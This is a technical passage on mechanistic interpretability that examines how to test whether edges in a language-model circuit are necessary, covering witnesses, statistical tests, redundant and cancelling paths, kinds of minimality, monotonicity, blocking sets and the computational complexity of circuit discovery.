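Suppose a circuit favours the right candidate by 3 logits on each of 1,000 prompts. Deleting edge $p$ lowers that lead by 5 on a single prompt and has no effect elsewhere. The answer on that prompt changes, so $p$ has a witness, but its mean effect is only 5/1,000 = 0.005. Two other invented edges show how little the mean reveals:

| Edge | Effect of deletion on the lead | Mean effect | Mean KL divergence | Witnesses |
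|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | −5 on one prompt, 0 on the rest | 0.005 | 0.0018 | 1 |
| $q$ | −0.005 on every prompt | 0.005 | below 0.000001 | 0 |
| $r$ | −2 on every prompt | 2 | 0.17 | 0 |

The mean effect doesn't distinguish $p$ from $q$. The divergence does, because for small changes it grows more than proportionally with the size of the change, but it is still far larger for $r$ than for $p$. Deleting every edge with a divergence below 0.01 would keep $r$ and remove $p$, the only one of the three with a witness.

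Sampling makes this worse because a random sample of 100 of these prompts leaves out the witness 90% of the time, and the measured effect of $p$ is then exactly zero.

### Comparing an edge with random ones

ACDC's threshold is a free choice. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, derive a standard from the model instead, by comparing each edge with edges that presumably do nothing. They measure an edge's effect as the average absolute change in the task score $s$ when the edge goes:

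$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\big|s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)\big|.$$

Each comparison edge comes from a random input-to-output path that is added to the circuit and brings in at least one new edge. One of the new edges is then deleted and the effect recorded. Repeating this 1,000 times, or 10,000 for the larger circuits, gives a reference distribution.

The null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data make it implausible, is that the tested edge $e^*$ has a larger effect than a random added edge more than 90% of the time:

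$$H_0:\quad P\big(\delta(e^*, C^*) > \delta(e_I, C_I)\big) > 0.9.$$

Here $C^*$ is the original circuit, $C_I$ is a copy with a random path added, and $e_I$ is the added edge that is deleted. Rejecting $H_0$ means that $e^*$ is unnecessary. Suppose $e^*$ beats 850 of 1,000 reference edges. If its true rate were 90%, it would be expected to beat about 900, give or take 10, so 850 is strong evidence against $H_0$.

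Testing each of a circuit's many edges at the usual 5% level would label some useful ones unnecessary by chance. Shi and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false rejection, at or below 5%. The docstring circuit has 24 edges, so the level for each is about 0.2%, and an edge counts as unnecessary only if it beats about 870 or fewer of 1,000 reference edges.

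Shi and colleagues' test retains an edge unless the evidence shows that it is idle, whereas Somani's definition counts an edge as necessary only once somebody has a witness. An edge that passes the test may have no witness, like $r$ above.

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Both circuits in transformers compiled from short programs passed, as did a small induction circuit. The circuits for indirect objects and for completing a year with a later one failed. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the year circuit, weakest first, with little loss of faithfulness. The docstring circuit passes in the paper's main results, but an appendix lists it among the failures, with fewer than half of its edges significantly above the reference distribution.

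The method's main weakness is its reference edges. If a random path happens to run through components that matter for the task, the standard is too high and useful edges look unnecessary. If the random edges do almost nothing, the standard is so low that an edge with a tiny effect passes. Shi and colleagues use the second problem to explain why they could remove some edges from the docstring circuit without harm, even though they report that circuit as minimal in their main results.

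A more recent method controls errors during the search. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits*, a 2026 paper from the computer-vision conference CVPR, selects edges with a single threshold on their marginal contributions. According to its abstract, a second threshold, based on a null hypothesis, controls family-wise errors. Without such control, if 32,000 edges all did nothing and each were tested at the 5% level, about 1,600 would look important by chance. Bonferroni's correction would lower the level for each edge to about 0.00016%.

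Error control makes it less likely that an edge is in the circuit because of sampling noise, but it doesn't show that an edge with a nonzero mean effect changes the model's decision. With enough prompts, even the 0.005-logit effect of edge $q$ becomes statistically significant.

### Removing edges as a group

In a careful group test, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* removed its 20 top-ranked edges together from the full model. Its prompts come in pairs such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing or an event. The score is the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for inanimate things. A faithfulness of 1 means that the ablated model's score equals the full model's score on the first prompt, and 0 means that it has fallen to the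 score on the second.

To test whether removing any 20 important edges would do the same damage, the study also removed successive blocks of 20 edges (ranks 21–40, 41–60 and so on to 200) and 100 random sets of 20 from the same range.

| Model | Faithfulness without the top 20 | Without the most damaging lower block | Without the most damaging random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
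| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

These controls are demanding because the alternatives came from the top 200 edges of graphs with many thousands. The top 20 edges are clearly special as a set, at least on the prompts tested. Those prompts exclude the pairs that each model initially got wrong, which were roughly half of the total.

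The controls don't show how much of the damage each of the 20 edges causes. The edge from the input to the first MLP has one of the highest scores in the ranking, and the difference between the two kinds of verb is already visible in the representations at that point. Removing that one edge could account for most of the collapse. The study removes edges cumulatively, so each step measures the effect of removing an edge after all the higher-ranked edges are gone, not the effect of removing it alone. Removing each of the 20 by itself on GPT-2's 4,221 evaluation pairs would take about 84,000 runs, a modest amount of compute for a model of that size. Even then, an edge could lack a witness only because another route compensates for its removal.

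The same gap appears in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which extracts 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a token that followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The study ran ACDC three times on each model in each of five conditions, which differed in how common the tokens were in the model's training data. For the circuits used to choose the thresholds, removing the edges reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. The paper takes this as confirmation that the edges are necessary for the task.

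The edges in a circuit are necessary as a group, but the study's other results suggest that many are not necessary individually. The circuits' edges differed between conditions and between repeated runs for the same condition. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. So a circuit can pass the group test perfectly even though most of its edges outside that core add little accuracy. According to the paper, individual edges can be dispensable when the computation has other routes.

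The size of the removed set also matters. The circuit for the smallest model, Pythia-70m, contained 32.9% of all edges. Removing a third of a network's edges would probably damage almost any behaviour, so an accuracy of zero is weaker evidence of necessity there than in Pythia-1.4b, where the circuit contained 2.6%.

Random controls have a further problem when deleted edges carry values from a partner prompt. Shi and colleagues compared removing a circuit with removing random sets of increasing size. For the indirect-object and year tasks, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. The effect disappeared under zero ablation. A plausible explanation is that a model with every edge replaced gives its normal answer to the partner prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes signals from the two prompts and can push the output further from the original than the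 partner prompt's answer is. Some of the damage in a group test may therefore come from this mixing, and a random set may cause less of it because it disrupts fewer important signals.

### Searching for inputs with large effects

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find a rare witness. Researchers can instead choose prompts for which the edge's signal should matter, as the animacy study does by varying only the verb. The study rejected an existing collection of sentence pairs because the sentences in each pair differed only in the final noun ("Amanda was respected by some" followed by "waitresses" or "picture"). The model has to predict that noun, so the prompts leave it out. The two prompts are then identical, and no deletion can have an effect.

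Even well-built pairs miss any edge whose signal they don't vary. A broader approach is to run many combinations and study the worst results, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. For each of three tasks, they drew 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones and ran the published circuit on all million combinations. Earlier evaluations had paired each prompt with a close match, but here the object and the place could differ as well as the names. The table gives the divergence between model and circuit.

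| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst cases shared features that did not show up in the averages. In the indirect-object task, many involved a romantic gift (a kiss or a necklace), which suggests that components outside the circuit become active in such sentences. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst cases shared one corrupted prompt, whose parameter `file` leaked into the circuit's answer.

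The year task shows why a large divergence isn't enough for a witness. In all ten of its worst cases, the circuit and the model had the same most likely answer. The divergence was large because the circuit spread its probability more widely than the model did. The prompt's year was high, which left few valid completions, while the corrupted year was low, which allowed nearly all completions.

Their method tests whole circuits against the full model, and it finds the worst cases among random draws without steering towards them. They also calculate how far such a sample can be trusted. Sort $n$ independent divergences and take the one at position $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$. The probability that it is at least as large as the true $p$-th percentile is

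$$F\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\ n,\ p\big),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative binomial distribution. With 1,282 draws, for instance, the value 96% of the way up the list is an upper bound on the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. The guarantee concerns percentiles, so it places no limit on the worst input of all. A prompt like the single witness for edge $p$ could lie beyond any percentile that one cares to bound.

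For single edges, a more directed search is possible with tools that already exist. The animacy study ranks edges by a method based on edge attribution patching, which estimates a deletion's effect from a gradient. Let $m$ be the winning candidate's lead on a prompt. Let $z_u$ be the output of the component where the edge starts, $z'_u$ its replacement, and $x_v$ the input of the component where the edge ends. The predicted change in the lead is

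$$\hat\Delta = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_{x_v} m.$$

Researchers normally combine these estimates over many prompts to rank the edges. One could instead keep them separate and select the prompts where $m + \hat\Delta$ is negative. A prompt with a lead of 0.8 and a predicted change of −1.1 is worth testing, while one with a lead of 6 and a predicted change of −1.5 probably isn't.

Gradients can estimate the effect of deleting every edge at once, using a few passes through the network per prompt. For a 400-edge circuit and 100,000 prompts, this replaces 40 million deletion runs with a few hundred thousand passes, plus a real deletion on each promising prompt. The real deletions are needed because the gradient describes only small changes, and removing an edge can be a large one. The estimate can produce false positives and can also miss witnesses, so finding none wouldn't show that an edge is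 idle.

### When a sampled test contains a proof

A witness found by random sampling, gradient search or guessing is equally valid, provided that the prompt belongs to the declared domain and the test deletes only that edge from the circuit.

Summary figures sometimes prove that a witness exists without identifying it. If accuracy on the same prompts changes after the deletion, at least one of those prompts is a witness. A change in the right candidate's mean lead over its strongest rival proves less. If the intact circuit was right on every sampled prompt and the mean lead becomes negative after the deletion, at least one individual lead must also have become negative, so there is a witness. But if the intact circuit already made errors, the mean lead can become negative without any decision changing. For example, the deletion might change the leads on two prompts from 5 and −1, which average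 2, to 0.5 and −1, which average −0.25.

A random sample can prove that an edge is necessary, but it can only estimate how often the edge matters. If deleting an edge changes the answer on 3 of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, the edge is necessary, and the true rate is plausibly between about 0.06% and 0.9%. Prompts found by a directed search can't be used to estimate this rate, because the search selected them for their effect. Thirty witnesses from a gradient search are compatible with a rate of 30 in 100 or 30 in a billion. Estimating the rate requires a separate random sample from the domain.

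## Redundant paths and minimal circuits

A necessity test that deletes one edge at a time can understate or overstate what a circuit needs. If two edges perform the same function, neither has a witness, even though the circuit needs at least one of them. Two edges that cancel each other out can both have witnesses, even though the circuit would work just as well with both removed.

### Two edges that back each other up

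In the two-input example, edges $a$ and $b$ both carry $2x_1$, and neither has a witness while the other is present. Deleting both lowers the score on (1,0) from 3.5 to −0.5 and changes the answer from A to B. This makes (1,0) a joint witness for the pair, which is an input where deleting the whole set changes the decision.

Deleting every edge without a witness at the same time leaves only $c$, and that circuit answers B on every input. Deleting one edge and then retesting the rest is safer. With $a$ gone, the scores on the four inputs are −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 and −2.5, so the answers stay the same, but $b$ now has a witness. Deleting $b$ first gives $a$ a witness instead.

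| Circuit | Witnesses for $a$ | Witnesses for $b$ | Witnesses for $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a, b, c\}$ | none | none | (1,1) |
| $\{b, c\}$ | not in the circuit | (1,0) | (1,1) |
| $\{a, c\}$ | (1,0) | not in the circuit | (1,1) |

The two smaller circuits both satisfy Somani's condition and make the same decisions. Only the order of pruning determines which one a researcher finds. A network with ten such pairs, each needed for different inputs, would contain $2^{10}$ = 1,024 circuits that all pass. A complete set of witnesses is therefore no evidence that a circuit is the only one that passes, or that another run of the search would find it.

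### Removing other edges first

The minimality criterion of Wang and colleagues handles backups by allowing the tester to remove some other components first. Adapted to edges and decisions, it counts $e$ as necessary under a contingency if

$$\exists K \subseteq E \setminus \{e\},\ \exists x \in D:\quad d_T(C_{E \setminus K}, x) \neq d_T(C_{E \setminus (K \cup \{e\})}, x).$$

Edge $a$ passes with the contingency set $K = \{b\}$ because, on input (1,0), the circuit without $b$ scores 1.5 and outputs A, while the circuit without $a$ or $b$ scores −0.5 and outputs B. Edge $b$ passes with $K = \{a\}$. Edge $c$ passes with $K$ empty, and the test with $K$ empty is Somani's original test.

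Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl use a similar device in their account of actual causes. An event can count as a cause if the outcome depends on it once certain other variables are held at suitable values, even if the outcome doesn't depend on it otherwise.

The size of the smallest $K$ that works roughly measures how much backup an edge has. It is zero for $c$ and one for $a$ and $b$. Finding it can take a lot of computation, because each edge of a 24-edge circuit has $2^{23}$ (about 8.4 million) possible contingency sets.

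The criterion can also be too generous. Add a fourth edge to the example,

$$d = -3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

which carries −3 on (1,0) and zero on the other inputs. The score on (1,0) falls from 3.5 to 0.5, so the answer is still A, and all four decisions are unchanged. Edge $d$ has no witness of its own. But with $K = \{b\}$, the score on (1,0) is −1.5 with $d$ and 1.5 without it, so $d$ passes the contingency test. The only thing $d$ ever does is push the circuit towards a wrong answer. To exclude edges like this, one can add the requirement that the circuit still gives the right answers after $K$ is removed and before $e$ is. Edge $a$ still passes with $K = \{b, d\}$, but no choice of $K$ works for $d$.

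### Missed causes

Philosophers call the problem with $a$ and $b$ overdetermination. On the counterfactual account of causation that David Lewis formalized in 1973, an effect depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause and would not happen without it. If two causes are present and each is enough to produce the effect, neither passes this test. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability researchers have adopted the counterfactual account without addressing its known difficulties, and that their methods therefore systematically miss such causes.

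Mueller also points out that counterfactual dependence does not always pass along a chain. The standard example is a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him and ducks. He ducks because of the boulder, and he survives because he ducked, but he doesn't survive because of the boulder.

The same thing can happen to an edge in the middle of a network. Suppose a component outputs 5, zeroing one of its incoming edges lowers this to 3, and the answer changes only if the output falls below 1. The edge has no witness, even though the component depends on the edge and the answer depends on the component.

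This matters most for researchers who want to know how a network builds up an intermediate signal. Mueller's case study starts from a published circuit for continuing numbered lists (predicting "4" after "1", "2" and "3") in Pythia-70m, a small language model. The circuit contained a layer-3 feature for "the next number", but no edges led into it, so the circuit didn't show how the model computed that feature. Mueller ran the search again, targeting the feature's activation instead of the model's output. The new circuit had layer-0 features for particular numbers, layer-1 features for sequences of numbers and layer-2 features for increasing sequences.

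A necessity test can make the same change by checking whether an intermediate feature is active instead of checking the projected decision. The resulting circuit is larger and messier. Mueller's search also found features for numbered citations, which may reflect the sample of text more than how the model counts.

Dependence passes along a chain of three components if the middle one lies on every path from the first to the last and the first can bring about every value of the middle one. Mueller takes these conditions from Halpern and thinks such bottlenecks are unlikely among the neurons or heads of a full network. A single-chain circuit, like Somani's for closing quotes, has such bottlenecks by construction, because everything outside the chain is switched off.

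### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts edges by how they combine at the receiving component. In an AND gate, the component needs all its incoming edges; in an OR gate, any one is enough; and in an ADDER gate, each makes its own contribution.

They tell the gates apart by removing and restoring edges. To remove an edge, they start from a normal run and give the edge its value from a corrupted prompt. To restore an edge, they start from the corrupted run and give the edge its normal value. For example, in a toy transformer, two attention heads each output 1, and the receiver computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ for AND or $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ for OR, where $x$ is the sum of the two outputs. For ADDER, the second head outputs 1.5 and the receiver computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. A missing edge carries zero.

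| Gate | Output with both edges | First only | Second only | Neither | Removing one edge reveals | Restoring one edge reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | both edges | neither |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | neither | both edges |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | both edges | both edges |

Most circuit searches only remove edges, so they handle OR gates poorly. ACDC finds one of the two edges into an OR gate, and the search order determines which. Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning learns a switch for each edge and also finds one, but which one depends on the switches' initial values. Edge attribution patching finds neither, because it estimates each edge's effect with the other edge intact.

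Chen and colleagues therefore run every search twice, once with removals and once with restorations. They label an edge AND if only the removal search finds it, OR if only the restoration search does, and ADDER if both do. They then removed one or two edges into the same receiver in GPT-2 small, on the Mary-and-John task, and measured how much the output changed. Removing two AND edges changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing one OR edge changed it very little, and removing two ADDER edges changed it much more than removing one. The double removals are a real check on the labels, but the single removals are hardly an independent one, because the labels came from similar interventions.

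They also compared circuits from the combined search with circuits of the same size from removals alone, at six sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges and on three tasks. Deleting the combined circuits from the model did more damage, as expected if they include backups that the removal search missed. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For 5,000-edge circuits on the Mary-and-John task, with Edge Pruning, two circuits from removals alone differed on average by about 510 more edges than two combined circuits. With ACDC, they differed by 127 more. So part of the randomness in circuit searches seems to come from an arbitrary choice between backups.

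The gates also fit what Wang and colleagues had found about individual heads. Nearly every OR gate received its edges from heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. For instance, an induction head needed input from both a head that detects repeated tokens and one that attends to the previous token.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits are no more faithful than ordinary ones. The edge labels depend on the two searches returning about the same number of edges. If the removal search returns many more, some ADDER edges are mislabeled as AND. The theoretical analysis covers only receivers that feed directly into the output.

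The type of gate also depends on what one measures. Measured by the score, $a$ and $b$ form an ADDER, because their values add up. Measured by the decision on (1,0), they form an OR gate, because either one lifts the score above zero. If the constant in the score were −2.5 instead of −0.5, with the same weights, the answer A would need both edges, and they would form an AND gate with a witness for each edge. An explanation of missing witnesses that uses these gates should therefore define them by the decision, because a witness is a changed decision.

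### Cancellation and four kinds of minimality

The gates as Chen and colleagues analyse them don't cover edges that cancel. Hadad and colleagues have an example in which cancellation is the whole point. Six components feed an XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. For two inputs that are each 0 or 1,

$$v_1 = x_2, \qquad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \qquad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0,$$

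where $\oplus$ stands for XOR. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, and so do the two copies of $x_1 \oplus x_2$, so the whole network outputs $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if it outputs $x_2$ on all four inputs with the other components set to zero. Hadad and colleagues use the network to separate four meanings of "minimal", from weakest to strongest:

| Kind | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example |
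|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular element breaks it | $\{v_1, v_6\}$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single element breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any non-empty set of elements breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer elements | $\{v_1\}$ |

(Their own example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal is $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$. But removing any one of those five changes the output, so it is locally minimal too.)

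The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ matters most for necessity tests because every component passes, even though $v_1$ alone is enough. Without $v_2$ or without $v_3$, the circuit computes $x_2 \oplus x_1$, which is wrong whenever $x_1$ is 1. Without $v_1$ it always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever $x_2$ is 1. Each component therefore has witnesses on half the domain, yet $v_2$ only cancels $v_3$. Adding a contingency set does not reveal this surplus, because $v_2$ already passes the test with $K$ empty. The surplus is visible only when $v_2$ and $v_3$ are deleted together.

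Cancellation doesn't require an XOR. Hadad and colleagues also describe a small network that computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + x$$

for $x$ between 0 and 1. Removing any one of the three hidden units changes the output, but removing both ReLU units doesn't. One can add as many cancelling pairs as one likes. With 50 pairs, a search that removes one element at a time keeps all 101 hidden units when one would do.

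These cases are constructed, and it isn't clear how often exact cancellation occurs in trained networks. For a test based on decisions, the cancellation needn't be exact, because two large contributions of opposite sign can each have a witness even if their sum barely affects the score.

### Witnesses and local minimality

As explained earlier, "every edge has a witness" and "the circuit is locally minimal" are the same property when the circuit matches the model's decisions throughout the domain. The proof is short and extends to sets of edges. Let $\Phi(E)$ mean that the circuit $C_E$ makes the same decision as the model $M$ on every input in $D$, and suppose that it does. For any non-empty set $S$ of edges in $E$,

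$$\Phi(E \setminus S) \text{ is false} \iff \exists x \in D:\ d_T(C_{E \setminus S}, x) \neq d_T(M, x)$$

$$\iff \exists x \in D:\ d_T(C_{E \setminus S}, x) \neq d_T(C_E, x).$$

The first step is the definition of $\Phi$. The second replaces the model's decision with the intact circuit's, which by assumption is the same on every input in $D$. The last line means that $S$ has a joint witness. Applying this to each single edge gives the result for local minimality. Applying it to every non-empty set of edges shows that a faithful circuit is subset-minimal exactly when each such set has a joint witness.

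Subset-minimality is stronger than local minimality, but it takes little compute to check in small circuits. Somani's six-edge bracket circuit has 64 subsets, including the full and empty sets, so testing them all on 128 inputs takes 8,192 runs. A single chain needs no such check, because removing one or more links leaves a circuit that gives the same answer for every input. Somani's quote-closing chain is therefore subset-minimal as well as locally minimal, at least for zero ablation on the 1,280 prompts. The model may still contain a different circuit with fewer edges.

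### Monotonicity

Testing all the subsets of a 400-edge circuit is impossible, but it is also unnecessary if the faithfulness test has a property called monotonicity. A test is monotonic if adding edges to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful:

$$E \subseteq E' \text{ and } \Phi(E) \implies \Phi(E').$$

Under a monotonic test, locally minimal circuits are subset-minimal. If a circuit stayed faithful after losing a set of edges $S$, it would also stay faithful with all but one edge of $S$ put back, so that edge could have been removed on its own. Single-edge witnesses are therefore enough to show subset-minimality, and hidden cancelling pairs are impossible.

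Monotonicity also guarantees that a single pass of greedy pruning ends in a subset-minimal circuit, as Hadad and colleagues prove. The pass goes through the elements once and removes each one if the circuit remains faithful without it. Suppose the pass returned $C$ but some smaller circuit $C'$ inside it were faithful. Pick an element of $C$ that is not in $C'$. When the pass tried to remove this element, the trial circuit still contained all of $C'$, so by monotonicity it was faithful. The pass would therefore have removed the element, which contradicts its being in $C$.

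Without monotonicity, one pass may not even reach local minimality, as the example with the fourth edge shows. Any circuit that keeps $d$ needs both $a$ and $b$, since with only one of them the score on (1,0) is −1.5. A pass in alphabetical order therefore keeps $a$, $b$ and $c$ and then removes $d$. In the resulting circuit $\{a, b, c\}$, neither $a$ nor $b$ has a witness any more, so a second pass removes $a$.

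The test is not monotonic here because $\{a, c\}$ is faithful and $\{a, c, d\}$ isn't. The same happens in the XOR network, where $\{v_1\}$ is faithful and $\{v_1, v_2\}$ isn't. Hadad and colleagues get local minimality in such cases by repeating the pass until nothing more can be removed, which takes a number of tests quadratic in the network's size. A binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit needs only a logarithmic number.

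If the test is monotonic, a necessary edge remains necessary in every smaller faithful circuit produced by further pruning, while an unnecessary edge may become necessary, as $b$ did. Without monotonicity, a necessary edge can also become unnecessary.

### When a test is monotonic

Zero ablation does not guarantee monotonicity, and neither does any other rule that fixes a single replacement value. Hadad and colleagues prove monotonicity for a stricter test that combines input-robustness with the patching-robustness of their vision experiments. The circuit must stay within the tolerance of the model on every input in a region $Z$, whatever values the outside components would take on inputs from a region $Z'$ that contains $Z$. A component added to the circuit takes the value it computes on the tested input, which was already among the permitted replacements. The larger circuit is therefore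 tested on only some of the cases that the smaller one has passed.

The proof also requires closure under concatenation, which means that if the network can produce one set of values in some components and another set in others, it can also produce the two together. This condition is demanding because later layers compute their values from earlier ones, so a network usually can't combine a layer-1 state from one image with a layer-2 state from another. Redundant edges clearly violate it, since edges $a$ and $b$ each carry 0 on some inputs and 2 on others, but one never carries 0 while the other carries 2.

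One could instead force closure by letting every missing edge take any of its usual values independently of the rest. In the example, this makes both copies necessary. If $a$ is missing and carries 2 while $x_1$ is 0, the score on (0,0) is 1.5 and the answer is wrong, so $\{b, c\}$ no longer passes. The only faithful circuit is $\{a, b, c\}$.

A theorem about a different problem explains why the ambiguity disappears. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studies when a sensor or a form field can be removed without losing information that a fixed system needs for its decisions. If all combinations of input values can occur, the individually necessary inputs form the only minimal sufficient set. If some combinations are missing, several minimal sufficient sets can exist. For example, if two inputs are always equal, either can replace the other.

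The theorem applies to the circuit if one treats the values on its three edges as the inputs to the final score. On the domain's four inputs, $(a, b, c)$ takes only the values (0,0,0), (2,2,0) and (2,2,−4). Either pair, $(a, c)$ or $(b, c)$, determines the answer, which gives the two rival circuits. If all eight combinations of the edge values could occur, all three edges would be necessary.

Independent replacement gives a single answer that doesn't depend on pruning order, but it requires testing states that the network never reaches, and it reports every backup as necessary. Zero ablation can keep just one copy, but the choice of copy is arbitrary. Zero ablation seems better for finding a short sufficient program, which is Somani's aim. Independent replacement is closer to what one would want for finding every component that could influence the decision.

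### Blocking sets

Redundancy is easier to describe in terms of the sets of edges a circuit can't do without. Hadad and colleagues call a set of elements a blocking set if every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. In the three-edge example with zero ablation, the faithful circuits are $\{a, c\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{a, b, c\}$, so the minimal blocking sets are $\{c\}$ and $\{a, b\}$. Because the faithfulness test is monotonic on these three edges, the blocking sets are exactly the sets with a joint witness in the full circuit. A single-edge test finds only blocking sets of size one, so it finds $\{c\}$ but misses $\{a, b\}$.

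Blocking sets also lead back to the smallest circuits. A hitting set is a set that contains at least one member of every set in a collection. To hit both $\{c\}$ and $\{a, b\}$ one needs $c$ and either $a$ or $b$, which gives $\{a, c\}$ and $\{b, c\}$, the two smallest faithful circuits. Hadad and colleagues prove that this always works under a monotonic test:

1. Suppose $C$ hits every blocking set but isn't faithful. Then the elements outside $C$ form a blocking set, because without them only $C$ is left. But $C$ doesn't hit that set, which is a contradiction.
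2. Any faithful circuit must hit every blocking set, by the definition of a blocking set.

The faithful circuits are therefore exactly the hitting sets, and the smallest hitting set is a cardinally minimal circuit. Conversely, the smallest set that hits every faithful circuit is the smallest blocking set, which is $\{c\}$ in the example.

This suggests a practical method of testing all sets of one edge, then two, then three, skipping any set that contains a known blocking set, and then computing the smallest hitting set of the blocking sets found. The size of this hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. If the hitting set is faithful, it is a smallest possible faithful circuit and the search can stop.

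Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 MNIST images with blocking sets of up to three neurons. The network has 31 neurons, so there are at most 4,991 such sets, compared with about two billion possible circuits. In some runs, the greedy search had already found a circuit as small as the bound, which proves that no smaller one exists for that image if the test is monotonic. In others, the circuit it found was larger than the bound, and the size of the smallest circuit could lie anywhere between the two. The method was the slowest of those they compared, and it scales badly because a 400-edge circuit has about 80,000 pairs of edges and more than ten million triples.

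### Necessary circuits and the cost of finding them

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) uses "necessary" for the same idea as a blocking set. It defines a necessary circuit as a set of neurons that shares at least one member with every sufficient circuit in the network, so removing the set disables the behaviour along with every backup. By this definition, $\{c\}$ and $\{a, b\}$ are both necessary circuits in the example. A figure caption in the paper describes necessary circuits more narrowly, as the units that all minimal sufficient circuits share, which would leave only $\{c\}$.

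This sense of "necessary" is much stronger than having a witness. Removing $v_1$ from the full XOR network makes the output 0 on every input, so $v_1$ has a witness. But $\{v_2, v_4\}$ computes the right answer without it. No single component belongs to every sufficient circuit, and the smallest necessary circuits, $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ and $\{v_1, v_4, v_5\}$, have three members each.

Adolfi and colleagues work out how hard it is to find different kinds of circuits in a multilayer perceptron. The problems in the table below all involve deleting neurons, but the paper also covers fixing neurons at a chosen value and patching in activations from other inputs. NP-hard problems have no known algorithm that is fast in every case. For coNP-complete problems, the hard part is confirming that no counterexample exists. $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are thought to be harder than both.

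| Problem | For one given input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit with at most $u$ neurons | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Find at most $u$ neurons whose removal changes the model's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a necessary circuit with at most $k$ neurons | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Confirm that removing up to $k$ neurons from a given set never changes the output | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
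| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | fast | open |

The first three problems stay hard even when the network is shallow or the requested circuit is small. The versions that ask for the smallest such set are also hard to approximate in all five of the ways that Adolfi and colleagues consider. We don't yet know whether a subset-minimal circuit of any size can be found quickly.

The results help explain the mixed record of existing searches. ACDC runs fast, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it works as well as it does because it is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which contain at least one essential component but may also contain many idle ones.

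Researchers may still be able to establish necessity, because the results are about the worst case and the proofs use networks built to be difficult. A trained network might have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. Good solvers also often make NP-complete problems manageable in practice. The fourth problem in the table becomes tractable when the given set is small, since 20 neurons have only about a million subsets, however large the model is.

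Most of the hard problems also involve choosing a circuit from exponentially many candidates, whereas a necessity test starts with a given circuit. If the domain is listed and of modest size, enumeration is practical both for the test and for pruning the circuit repeatedly until it is locally minimal.

That conclusion depends on the domain being listed. Simas proves that checking whether at least one input can be removed is coNP-complete when a compact formula defines the system and every combination of Boolean inputs must be considered. The same check is easy with a complete table of the inputs, but the table for $n$ Boolean inputs has $2^n$ rows.

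## What a bounded input domain allows one to conclude

A researcher who can't list every input of interest can test part of the input domain. Any witness found there is also a witness in the full domain, so an edge shown to be necessary remains necessary. But an edge with no witness in the tested part may have one elsewhere, and a circuit that matches its reference program on the tested inputs may not match it on the rest.

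### Enlarging and shrinking the domain

Fix the circuit, the candidate tokens, the tie rule and the values that replace deleted edges. Let $W_D(e)$ be the set of witnesses for edge $e$ in domain $D$, and let $D'$ be a larger domain that contains $D$. Whether an input is a witness depends only on two runs of the circuit on that input, so

$$W_D(e) = W_{D'}(e) \cap D.$$

An edge that is necessary on $D$ is also necessary on the larger domain $D'$, because every member of $W_D(e)$ is also in $W_{D'}(e)$. It follows that if $W_{D'}(e)$ is empty, so is $W_D(e)$. Agreement with a reference program also carries over only from the larger domain to the smaller one, because it may fail on a single added input.

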